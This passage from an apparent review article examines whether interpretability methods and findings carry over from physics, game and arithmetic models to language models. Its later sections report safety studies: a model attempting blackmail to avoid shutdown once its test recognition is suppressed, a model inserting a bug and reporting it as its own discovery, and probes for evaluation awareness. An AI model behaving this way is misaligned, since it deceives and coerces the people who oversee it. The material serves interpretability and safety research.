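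The ranking did little to shorten the list. The top feature had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy in the main simulation. The researchers shuffled the time steps to estimate the correlations that chance would produce, and set a threshold of 0.30. About 10 per cent of the features, or more than 2,000, exceeded it.

Part of this difficulty comes from the method. Enstrophy and many activations change gradually during a simulation, and two gradual trends often correlate by chance. Shuffling destroys the trends, so a threshold set by shuffling is too low. Part also comes from the domain, because a growing vortex changes rotation, mixing and pressure together, and a feature for any of these would correlate with enstrophy.

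Features also lost their apparent meaning over time. Early on, the same features marked the same bands of fluid in two simulations with different settings. Later they no longer did, and a feature could change its pattern completely from one time step to the next. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not tell whether the method or the model was responsible. The SAE may have divided the activations badly, or the relevant information may be in other layers. Walrus may also spread its representation over many weak features, and the flow becomes more complicated over time.

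The features also did not match the quantities that physicists use to describe flows. Some were active mainly on one side of the boundary between two layers of fluid. Such a feature could be a useful unit for predicting the flow or an artefact of the SAE. It is hard to tell which, because a fluid flow, unlike a chessboard, has no agreed list of parts to compare the features with.

One problem clearly came from Walrus, whose next-step predictions looked identical to the simulation but had too little structure at medium scales and too much at small ones. The researchers found this by measuring the flow's energy at each scale. This matters for the steering results too, because an image can look right when the physics is wrong.

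The two studies of Walrus do not contradict each other. Fear and colleagues found a vortex direction in the last block using simulations chosen with and without vortices. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used an SAE to find the important features of a middle layer without that information. A direction can change the output as intended even if an SAE does not isolate it. A fairer comparison would be to train an SAE on the last block and check whether any feature matches the vortex direction. Standard SAEs may also be the wrong tool. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that they apply the same simple activation rule to every feature and so may merge several physical mechanisms.

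### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In all these cases, the researchers assumed that a good model might compute with familiar physical quantities. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on planets orbiting a sun, where one short equation gives the force:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

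They then tested what the network would learn from a little extra training. If it already represented masses, positions and velocities, it should quickly learn other quantities that depend on them, but it failed to do so across 100 small artificial tasks of this kind. It often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network to predict the strength of the force and used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to summarise its predictions. The search produced a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three did not include distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time from an oracle model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

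The oracle had an advantage. The transformer saw only positions, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so its data held little information about mass. But this advantage does not explain why the formulas got distance wrong.

The test shows how a network learns new tasks, but it doesn't reveal everything the network represents. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello, and these did poorly. When they trained one to output the board, it often gave a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. Yet the earlier editing experiments on Othello-GPT showed that a similar network uses the board to predict moves. A network can therefore use a quantity without relying on it to learn something new.

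Posner and colleagues call the orbit study the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation, but later experiments suggest a less dramatic interpretation. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the original network represented positions. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so at the start of training it treated neighbouring positions as unrelated symbols. Linear probes could recover the coordinates from these tokens with an r² of only 0.86, and a network needs accurate positions to calculate distances.

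The researchers trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then probed for the force and for the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, which Kepler had described before Newton explained it:

| Past positions available | Force (r²) | Ellipse (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The force was easier to read from the network given only two positions, while the ellipse was easier to read from the network given 100, which also made better predictions. The network with the longer history seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, which is also correct physics, although it does not use force. The researchers did not intervene on either quantity, so the evidence that the networks use them is only correlational.

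If an SAE finds no feature for force in a network that predicts orbits well, the SAE may have failed, or the network may be using the orbit's ellipse instead. Knowing the exact equations does not settle which, because they allow more than one way to calculate the same orbit. The two networks in *From Kepler to Newton* could be a useful test of SAEs and other methods. A good method should find force in one network and the ellipse in the other, and interventions should confirm the difference. So far, only probes have found force and the ellipse in these networks, and they found the ellipse because the researchers already knew Kepler's laws.

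## Which methods and findings have carried over to language models

Interpretability methods, evaluations that grade those methods, and findings about what networks compute can all be candidates for transfer to language models from other models, such as chess engines or weather models. To count as transfer, a case should meet three conditions: researchers first built or selected the method, evaluation, or finding on another kind of model, someone later used it on a language model, and it then beat an existing baseline or made a correct prediction. The third condition is needed because most interpretability tools will run on any transformer, so using one on a language model shows little by itself.

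| Case | Kind | Began outside language models? | Used on language models? | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*-annealing | Method | Mostly | Yes | Beat the standard SAE, but other kinds did better |
| Filtering with a weaker model | Method | Yes | Its developers tested it only on chess | None to report |
| Board-game scores for SAEs | Evaluation | Yes | Not directly | Agreed with part of a later ranking |
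| Linear representations | Finding | No | Already known there | Not a case of transfer |
| Circles for addition | Finding | Yes | Yes | Right for ordinary addition, wrong for months |
| Curved map of species | Finding | No | Similar curves already known there | Not a case of transfer |

Only *p*-annealing and the circles for addition pass all three tests, and both have qualifications.

### Language models usually came first

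Most methods have moved from language models to models trained on non-human data. Cunningham and colleagues tested SAEs on a language model in 2023, and Simon and Zou applied them to a protein model a year later. Researchers also took transcoders and the idea of induction heads from language models to protein models. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela with activation patching, which researchers already used on language models.

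SAEs went from images to language before they reached chess and biology. Karvonen and colleagues trace their mathematics to research on sparse coding in the 1990s, some of it in neuroscience. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, note that early SAEs learned directly from images and found features such as edges.

### From board games to SAEBench

The method that comes closest to having carried over from game models to language models is *p*-annealing, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty while an SAE trains. Karvonen and colleagues used games to score the method, but they adapted it from compressive sensing, a branch of signal processing, rather than from work on chess. Many of the team also experimented on ordinary text.

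Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) then included *p*-annealing in a much larger comparison, *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and scored them on eight measures. Text has no board to reconstruct, so they could not use the board-game scores. Several of the new measures rely instead on labelled facts about words and texts.

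One SAEBench test measures feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The S feature is redundant whenever the "short" feature is active, so the sparsity penalty favours switching it off for that word. The S feature might then respond to 95 per cent of words starting with S and miss the rest for no obvious reason. The test trains a probe to find the direction for the first letter, then measures how much of it other features have taken over. Another test checks whether the model can be made to place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. A third checks whether information about gender can be removed from a classifier that is supposed to detect professions.

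The board-game study and SAEBench have three kinds of SAE in common: standard, Gated and *p*-annealed. Their results compare as follows:

| Comparison | Board games | SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| *p*-annealed and standard | *p*-annealed better | *p*-annealed better on most measures of separating concepts |
| *p*-annealed and Gated, on preserving the model's predictions | Gated better | Gated better |
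| *p*-annealed and Gated, on representing concepts | About equal coverage | *p*-annealed better on absorption |
| Larger and smaller dictionaries | Larger better | Larger better at reconstruction, worse on absorption |

The agreement is only weak evidence that results on games predict results on language models. Three kinds of SAE can be ranked in only six ways, so two rankings would match by chance one time in six. Researchers also already knew from work on language models that the standard SAE was weak. The 2024 board-game study did not include the kinds that did best in SAEBench. BatchTopK had the best reconstruction at high sparsity, and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, led on five of the eight measures.

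Larger dictionaries did better on both board-game scores, but tests on language models revealed a drawback. In SAEBench, going from about 4,000 features to 65,000 improved reconstruction and made features easier to describe, but absorption got worse for every kind of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The chess SAEs may have had the same problem, because many of their features detected combinations of pieces, and a feature for a combination makes separate features for its pieces redundant. Absorption would lower the coverage score, but so would other failures, and the score can't be used to tell them apart.

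Karvonen and colleagues found that the usual measures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), sparsity and reconstruction, missed differences that showed up when they checked the SAEs of game models against the true board. The same problem appeared in language models, where Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse than some other SAEs on the usual measures but were much better at separating concepts.

Rankings of SAEs can also change from one language model to another. Matryoshka SAEs were better at removing unwanted information, such as gender, in Gemma-2-2B but not in the smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents the relevant concepts less well. A ranking from a chess network would therefore need to be checked on language models.

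### Filtering, linear states and curved maps

Jenner and colleagues made their chess results much clearer by keeping only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network failed. A researcher could easily do the same with text by keeping prompts that a large model answers correctly and a small one does not, then choosing altered prompts that change the large model's answer but barely affect the small one's. The results for Leela don't show whether the remaining prompts would isolate one ability, as the puzzles did, or reflect a mixture of better grammar, more knowledge and better reasoning.

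Researchers had proposed linear representations for word vectors ten years before a linear representation of the board was found in Othello-GPT, though the Othello result is sometimes treated as a discovery that later helped with language models. Peng and colleagues also cite work from 2019 in which a linear transformation recovered parts of speech from a language model's activations. Othello added an exact board state against which researchers could check such representations.

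Researchers found circles representing weekdays and months in language models before they found the curved map of species in Evo 2. But the idea that a network might calculate with circles came from work on small networks trained only on arithmetic.

### Modular addition with sines and cosines

Adding hours on a clock is addition modulo 12. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 is 2 more than 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, each with the correct answer. Every number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

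The network quickly memorised its training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it suddenly began to answer the remaining pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. It stores an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combines them using the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

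sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 becomes 240 degrees, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The number 6 becomes 180 degrees, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The identities then give

cos(α + β) = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(α + β) = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle for 2 o'clock. No step is needed to subtract 12, because the circle wraps around.

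To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate as cos(α + β − γ), where γ is the candidate's angle. On the clock, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8 scores −1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a single circle is imprecise because neighbouring answers score so high. With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer's neighbours would score 0.998.

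The network therefore uses several circles with steps of different sizes. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed most closely uses five circles. Moving from one number to the next turns the angle on these circles by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360/113 degrees, respectively. If all five circles are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

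The evidence for this mechanism is unusually complete. The identity for the cosine requires two products with coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and in the MLP layer's output on the first circle, their coefficients are 44.6 and −43.6. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and replacing the outputs with this sum lowered the test loss. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

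Knowing the mechanism also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. They found that the circular mechanism had developed gradually before the sudden improvement, which came as training removed the memorised answers.

Small networks do not always solve the task this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings produced a different mechanism. Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime also seemed to work differently, because they appeared to need almost every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was an artefact of analysing the networks with the frequencies that suit addition.

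For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7, with 2 equal to 3², 6 to 3³ and 5 to 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and they can see that the network multiplies by adding exponents. Othello-GPT was similarly hard to interpret until researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

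### The helix in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99, which the three models got right 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the time. They already had reason to expect circles, because a 2024 study had found wave-like number representations in GPT-2-XL and other language models (described in *Close enough?*, 2026).

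Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for a number *a* as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix C, which they fitted to the model's activations, converts this list into a full activation. The first entry gives a straight line along which numbers increase. Each value of T adds a circle that repeats every T numbers, and a line combined with a circle traces a helix. The numbers 27 and 37 share a position on the circle with period 10 because both end in 7, but they have different positions on the line and on the circle with period 100.

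To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a problem with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the original, and measured how much the score for the original answer rose. They compared the helix with the actual activation, with the nine main directions of variation, and with a polynomial of the same size:

| Task | Actual activation | Helix | Main directions | Polynomial |
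|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix preserves most of the information GPT-J needs to add and subtract. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, which suggests that the result isn't just due to a flexible curve's ability to fit almost anything. On three of the other tasks, the main directions of variation did better than the helix, so GPT-J's representations of numbers must have some structure that the helix leaves out.

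The rest of GPT-J's process also resembles the small network's. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy information about both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found the two numbers and their sum inside the models, but could not isolate the calculation in between, which would apply the trigonometric identity. They say that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it either, although the products it requires were visible in the small network's MLP output. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that language models may use this mechanism alongside others, and cite a rival account in which individual neurons apply many separate rules of thumb.

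The language models also use different circles from the small network. Their periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit decimal numbers, while the small network's frequencies are unrelated to decimal digits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in older word embeddings. The same peaks appeared even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so a peak does not show that a model has learned arithmetic.

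A small example shows why. Suppose each number from 0 to 5 has a single value:

| Version | Values for 0, 2, 4 | Values for 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 1, 1.1, 1.2 |
| B | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 |

In both versions, odd numbers average 1 higher than even ones, so the peak at period 2 is equally large. A threshold of 0.5 separates odd from even in version A, but no threshold does in version B. Fu and colleagues saw this difference between a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text. Both had the peaks, but a linear probe could read a number's last digit only from the transformer. This criticism applies to studies that look only at peaks. The patching results for GPT-J are stronger evidence because they show an effect on the model's answers.

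### A wrong prediction about months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. Months should be the best case for modular addition, because language models represent them in a circle. The model could have turned August's position by 180 degrees, as in the clock example.

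They showed this by patching between the two kinds of question. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a question about months into an addition problem, Llama gave the sum, such as 14, in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting those where it answered 114 instead. It never answered with a month. Copying the activation from 6 + 8 into questions about other months also worked, making Llama answer "February".

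In Llama, the same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, using periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The model places the month named in the question on a circle, but it computes the sum before a circle for the answer appears in layers 22 to 25. Steering the periodic features changed the answers as expected, although Feucht and colleagues had to make the features ten times larger than normal.

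The small arithmetic network led researchers to a correct expectation about ordinary addition and a wrong one about months. The circle of months made the false explanation plausible, and researchers discovered the error only by intervening on the model.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

SAEs produced interpretable features in chess, protein, genome and weather models, but did poorly in a series of tests on language models. Peng and colleagues summarise two large evaluations from 2025. In the first, Kantamneni's team compiled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the model's activations, even with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where the SAE's simpler description of each activation might have helped.

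In the second evaluation, Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model directly, beat the SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning also steered the model better than the SAE did. In response to this research, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would give SAEs lower priority.

Linear probes had already beaten SAEs on board-game models, as they did in these tests on language models. There was reason to expect this even without the chess results. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation, so a probe trained on the activation with enough labelled examples should usually do at least as well. On proteins, however, the SAE-based probes that Adams and colleagues trained performed about as well as ordinary ones, so the protein results would have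 been a poor guide to the tests on language models.

Peng and colleagues reply that the negative results all concern concepts the researcher specified in advance. Someone who wants to detect a known concept can collect examples and train a probe. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which concept matters, because it produces a list of candidates. Researchers have used SAEs this way to find what makes people click on a headline, and which concepts a language model represents while it writes a poem. The concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, but a researcher might not have known that it predicts clicks.

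The distinction between detecting known concepts and discovering new ones is reasonable, and it fits the uses of SAEs in biology. Discovery is harder to evaluate than detection, which can be scored for accuracy, because a list of discoveries does not show what is missing. The board-game scores could measure what was missing, but this is rarely possible with text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) mentions a partial exception, in which Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, could name every London borough but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

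O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed attribute the weaknesses of SAEs to the breadth of the text they are usually trained on. An SAE has a fixed number of features, and these go to the most common patterns. When the researchers trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, the SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than general ones of the same size. Part of this advantage is expected, because the comparison used the kind of text the medical SAEs were trained on. Chess positions and protein sequences are also narrow domains. If narrowness makes SAEs work better, results from chess and protein models will overstate how well SAEs work on a general language model, but they may be a fair guide to an SAE trained on one subject.

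### What a shared architecture predicts

The main reason to expect transfer is that Leela, ESM-2 and most language models are transformers, so the same tools work on all of them. Some mechanisms also recur. Pomerants and colleagues found induction heads in protein models trained on no ordinary text. Mechanisms can recur across architectures too. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures uses the same trigonometric identities as the small transformer.

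Fu and colleagues provide the best evidence against relying on architecture. They trained the same transformer, with the same optimiser, on altered versions of the same text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the periodic peaks remained, but a probe could no longer recover whether a number was odd or what its last digit was. Limiting how many numbers appeared together, or how much context the network received, also weakened this structure. Architecture also mattered, since the LSTM failed to learn the structure from the original text until the researchers added residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer.

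Networks trained directly on addition also varied in what they learned. When an answer was long enough to need several tokens, each holding three digits, the network had to add modulo 1,000 and learned circular representations. When the answer fitted in one token, what it learned depended on the optimiser. The way text is divided into tokens can therefore determine whether a mechanism from a small network appears in a larger one.

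A shared computation seems to predict transfer better than a shared architecture does. Circular representations for addition appeared in a small transformer, in language models and in an image generator, all of which had to add. But it is hard to know beforehand which computation a language model will use. The question about August looked like addition modulo 12, but Llama used ordinary addition.

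## What language models contain that these models lack

Small networks and language models share some computations, such as addition. But safety researchers also want to know how a language model represents its user, what character it is playing, whether it has detected a test, whether it intends to deceive, and whether its stated reasoning matches its computation. None of these has a clear counterpart in a chess or protein model.

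### The user

A chatbot may answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent models become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for the representation behind such differences in three open models. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in thousands of conversations, covering 13 attributes such as income, trust in AI, and benign or adversarial intent. They then trained two linear maps, one to compress the model's activation into 128 numbers and another to write those numbers into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, until the copy gave the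 same answers as the original. Researchers can therefore read the 128 numbers and edit them.

In Llama-3.1-8B, editing these numbers changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for steering the full activation and 13 per cent for a random direction. The edits also changed answers about other attributes 37 per cent of the time, so they were not very precise.

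Inferred intent also predicted refusals. Across 390 prompts, a classifier using it alone ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 94 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of a user model, because a harmful request is itself a sign of bad intent. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found a similar problem in a 2024 study of user attributes, where a classifier given only the wording did almost as well as the probes.

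The editing experiment is better evidence because the wording stays the same. Shifting the inferred intent towards benign lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 98 to 62 per cent, while editing gender had little more effect than a random edit. However, the intent edit could change how the model represents the request rather than the person.

The closest counterpart in a game model to a language model's representation of its user is Chess-GPT's estimate of player skill, which it learned from human games. A network trained on games between engines of different strengths might learn a similar estimate without human data, and researchers would know each engine's true strength. But nothing in its training would lead it to represent whether someone plans to misuse its answers.

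### The assistant's character

Developers first train a language model to predict text by many kinds of writer, then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how firmly three models keep to this character. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant or ghost, using five prompts per role. They averaged the activations for each role and defined a direction:

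*v* = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation across the other roles)

In simulated conversations about coding, the models stayed near the assistant end of this axis. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the activation's projection onto *v*, scaled to length 1:

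*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

If τ is 2, the formula adds 0.5*v* when the projection is 1.5 and changes nothing when it is 3. Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. But the right minimum may depend on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that values calibrated on English did not transfer to other languages.

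A self-play chess engine has no comparable set of characters. Chess-GPT comes closer. After a random opening, it predicts a weak player's moves although it can play better. Researchers could test the same kind of minimum on its skill direction and measure the effect in games won. But unlike an assistant's character, which combines many human traits, chess skill has an agreed scale. When Lu and colleagues took models from before assistant training and steered them towards the assistant end, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists, consultants and other people in supportive professions. The assistant's character therefore seems to build on human roles learned from text.

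### Knowledge of being tested

A safety test is misleading if a model behaves well only because it has detected the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The probe's direction was the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt.

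In six open-weight models, the probe separated ordinary chat prompts from honesty-benchmark prompts with a score above 0.7 (chance is 0.5) at the best layer. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs did not mention a test. The probe's score for a prompt was also only weakly correlated with whether the output mentioned one (below 0.19 in every model).

A score of 0.7 is modest, and benchmark prompts differ from chats in style and subject, so the probe may partly detect those differences. Heidari and colleagues also found that steering three of the models towards the evaluator side made them mention tests more often. The direction therefore affects the output, but since it was derived from the words "AI evaluator", it might simply make a model talk about evaluators.

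An ordinary chess engine gains nothing from recognising a test. Researchers could create a rough counterpart to a language model's test recognition by rewarding a game-playing agent for different behaviour depending on whether a marker shows that a monitor is present. They would know when the marker was present, so they could measure exactly how often a probe detects the monitor correctly. Unlike a language model, this agent would not have to infer from indirect clues that someone had staged the situation.

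### How the J-lens works

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that depends more directly on language. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features that someone must then name. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead starts with the tokens in the model's vocabulary and finds a direction for each one:

1. Run the model on a text and pick an activation *h* at one layer and position.
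2. Calculate how a very small change in *h* would change the last layer's activation at that position and all later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian.
3. Repeat this across many positions in 1,000 texts and average the matrices to get one matrix *J* for the layer.
4. Multiply any new activation by *J*, then apply the model's own final step, which turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token.

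As a formula, this is

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

where *W* is the matrix in the model's final step, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, either now or later.

Averaging shrinks effects that depend on one context. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in one text and has no effect in nine others, while a second direction raises it by 1 in all ten. Their average effects are 0.2 and 1, so the lens associates the word mainly with the second direction.

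Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by adding a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It works like an SAE dictionary in which every feature already has a name. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations.

They tested whether the model uses these directions by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, and Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. If the two directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for example, the swap would change an activation of (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9, 0.5).

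Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that Claude first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. This counts against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

The J-lens misses some of the model's processing. It has directions only for single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Without the J-space, Claude still did about as well on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge,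 so Anthropic, which develops Claude, overstates the result when its summary says Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

Researchers could run the same calculation on Othello-GPT, but its 60 tokens are squares on the board. The lens might show which squares the network predicts players will use later, which would help researchers study look-ahead. It could not return a word such as "fake" or "test", because it can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary.

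### Unstated reasoning and deceptive intent

The spider experiment shows that a language model can use a step it never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues also found this in a safety test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. Claude learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. The researchers removed the J-lens directions for about 30 words related to tests, such as "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which Claude said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Claude still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour.

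A chess network has no stated reasoning to compare with its computation. Researchers could train one to write its expected line of play before it moves, then check whether the moves it writes are the ones that affect its choice. Both the line and the test would use only chess moves.

The evidence on deceptive intent is more anecdotal. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to six scenarios from safety audits. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as Claude changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before Claude had written anything about deception.

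Six scenarios are too few to estimate how often such a detector would be wrong, and the words are ambiguous. "Fake" also appeared in the blackmail test, where it seems to refer to the staged emails, and in a scenario where Claude received fabricated search results. A detector based on this word could flag Claude as deceptive when Claude had only recognized someone else's deception.

Poker offers a partial substitute for studying deception in language models. A program can learn to bluff through self-play, and researchers can tell from its cards exactly when it is bluffing. But bluffing is part of the game, and a program can do it by betting on weak hands at the right frequency, without needing to represent what an overseer believes or wants.

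### Reading and asking

The simplest method that depends on language is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI gives the example of a model that reasons it should follow instructions because a monitor might catch violations, which anyone can read without a probe. Heidari and colleagues showed that this method is not enough, since their probe's signal was almost unrelated to the models' written statements.

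Written reasoning can still help a model reach its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions, Claude's performance on maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They suggest that writing down intermediate results means Claude doesn't have to hold them internally.

Researchers can also ask a language model about its own activations. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought, then added the "lightning" direction to its activations while it read the message. When asked what it had detected, Claude reported lightning, and the method worked for most of the concepts they tried. This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the J-lens selects directions that tend to produce a particular word. However, Claude did not say "lightning" earlier in its answer, so the direction did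 not simply force Claude to say the word.

Training can make such reports more reliable. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect and name added directions. They detected up to 95.5 per cent of additions for concepts they had not seen in training, with no false alarms on unmodified runs. Detecting steering did not help the models resist it, and steering affected their answers to factual questions more after fine-tuning than before.

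A model can report its own state correctly without having examined it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined a task in which models predict which of two conflicting beliefs will dominate. Probes given only the initial representations of the names involved predicted this at least as well as the models did. The models could therefore have answered from facts about those names, such as how common they are.

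Researchers could train a chess network to output a special token when someone adds a direction to its activations. This would test whether a network can learn to detect changes to its own activations, but the network could report them only with tokens researchers had already defined.

### Planning in Sokoban

There is still a good case for studying some of these topics in game-playing models, because planning, search and learned goals do not require language, and human-sounding output can confuse the interpretation. In the blackmail test, the J-lens showed "survival" and "murder" before Claude had answered. These words might reflect Claude's own aims or just what any reader would associate with such a plot. A planned move in a game is easier to check because researchers can see whether the agent makes it.

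*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies planning in a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

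Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To find the sequences, they trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted these directions far better from the network's activations than from the board itself. Together, the predictions formed routes across the board.

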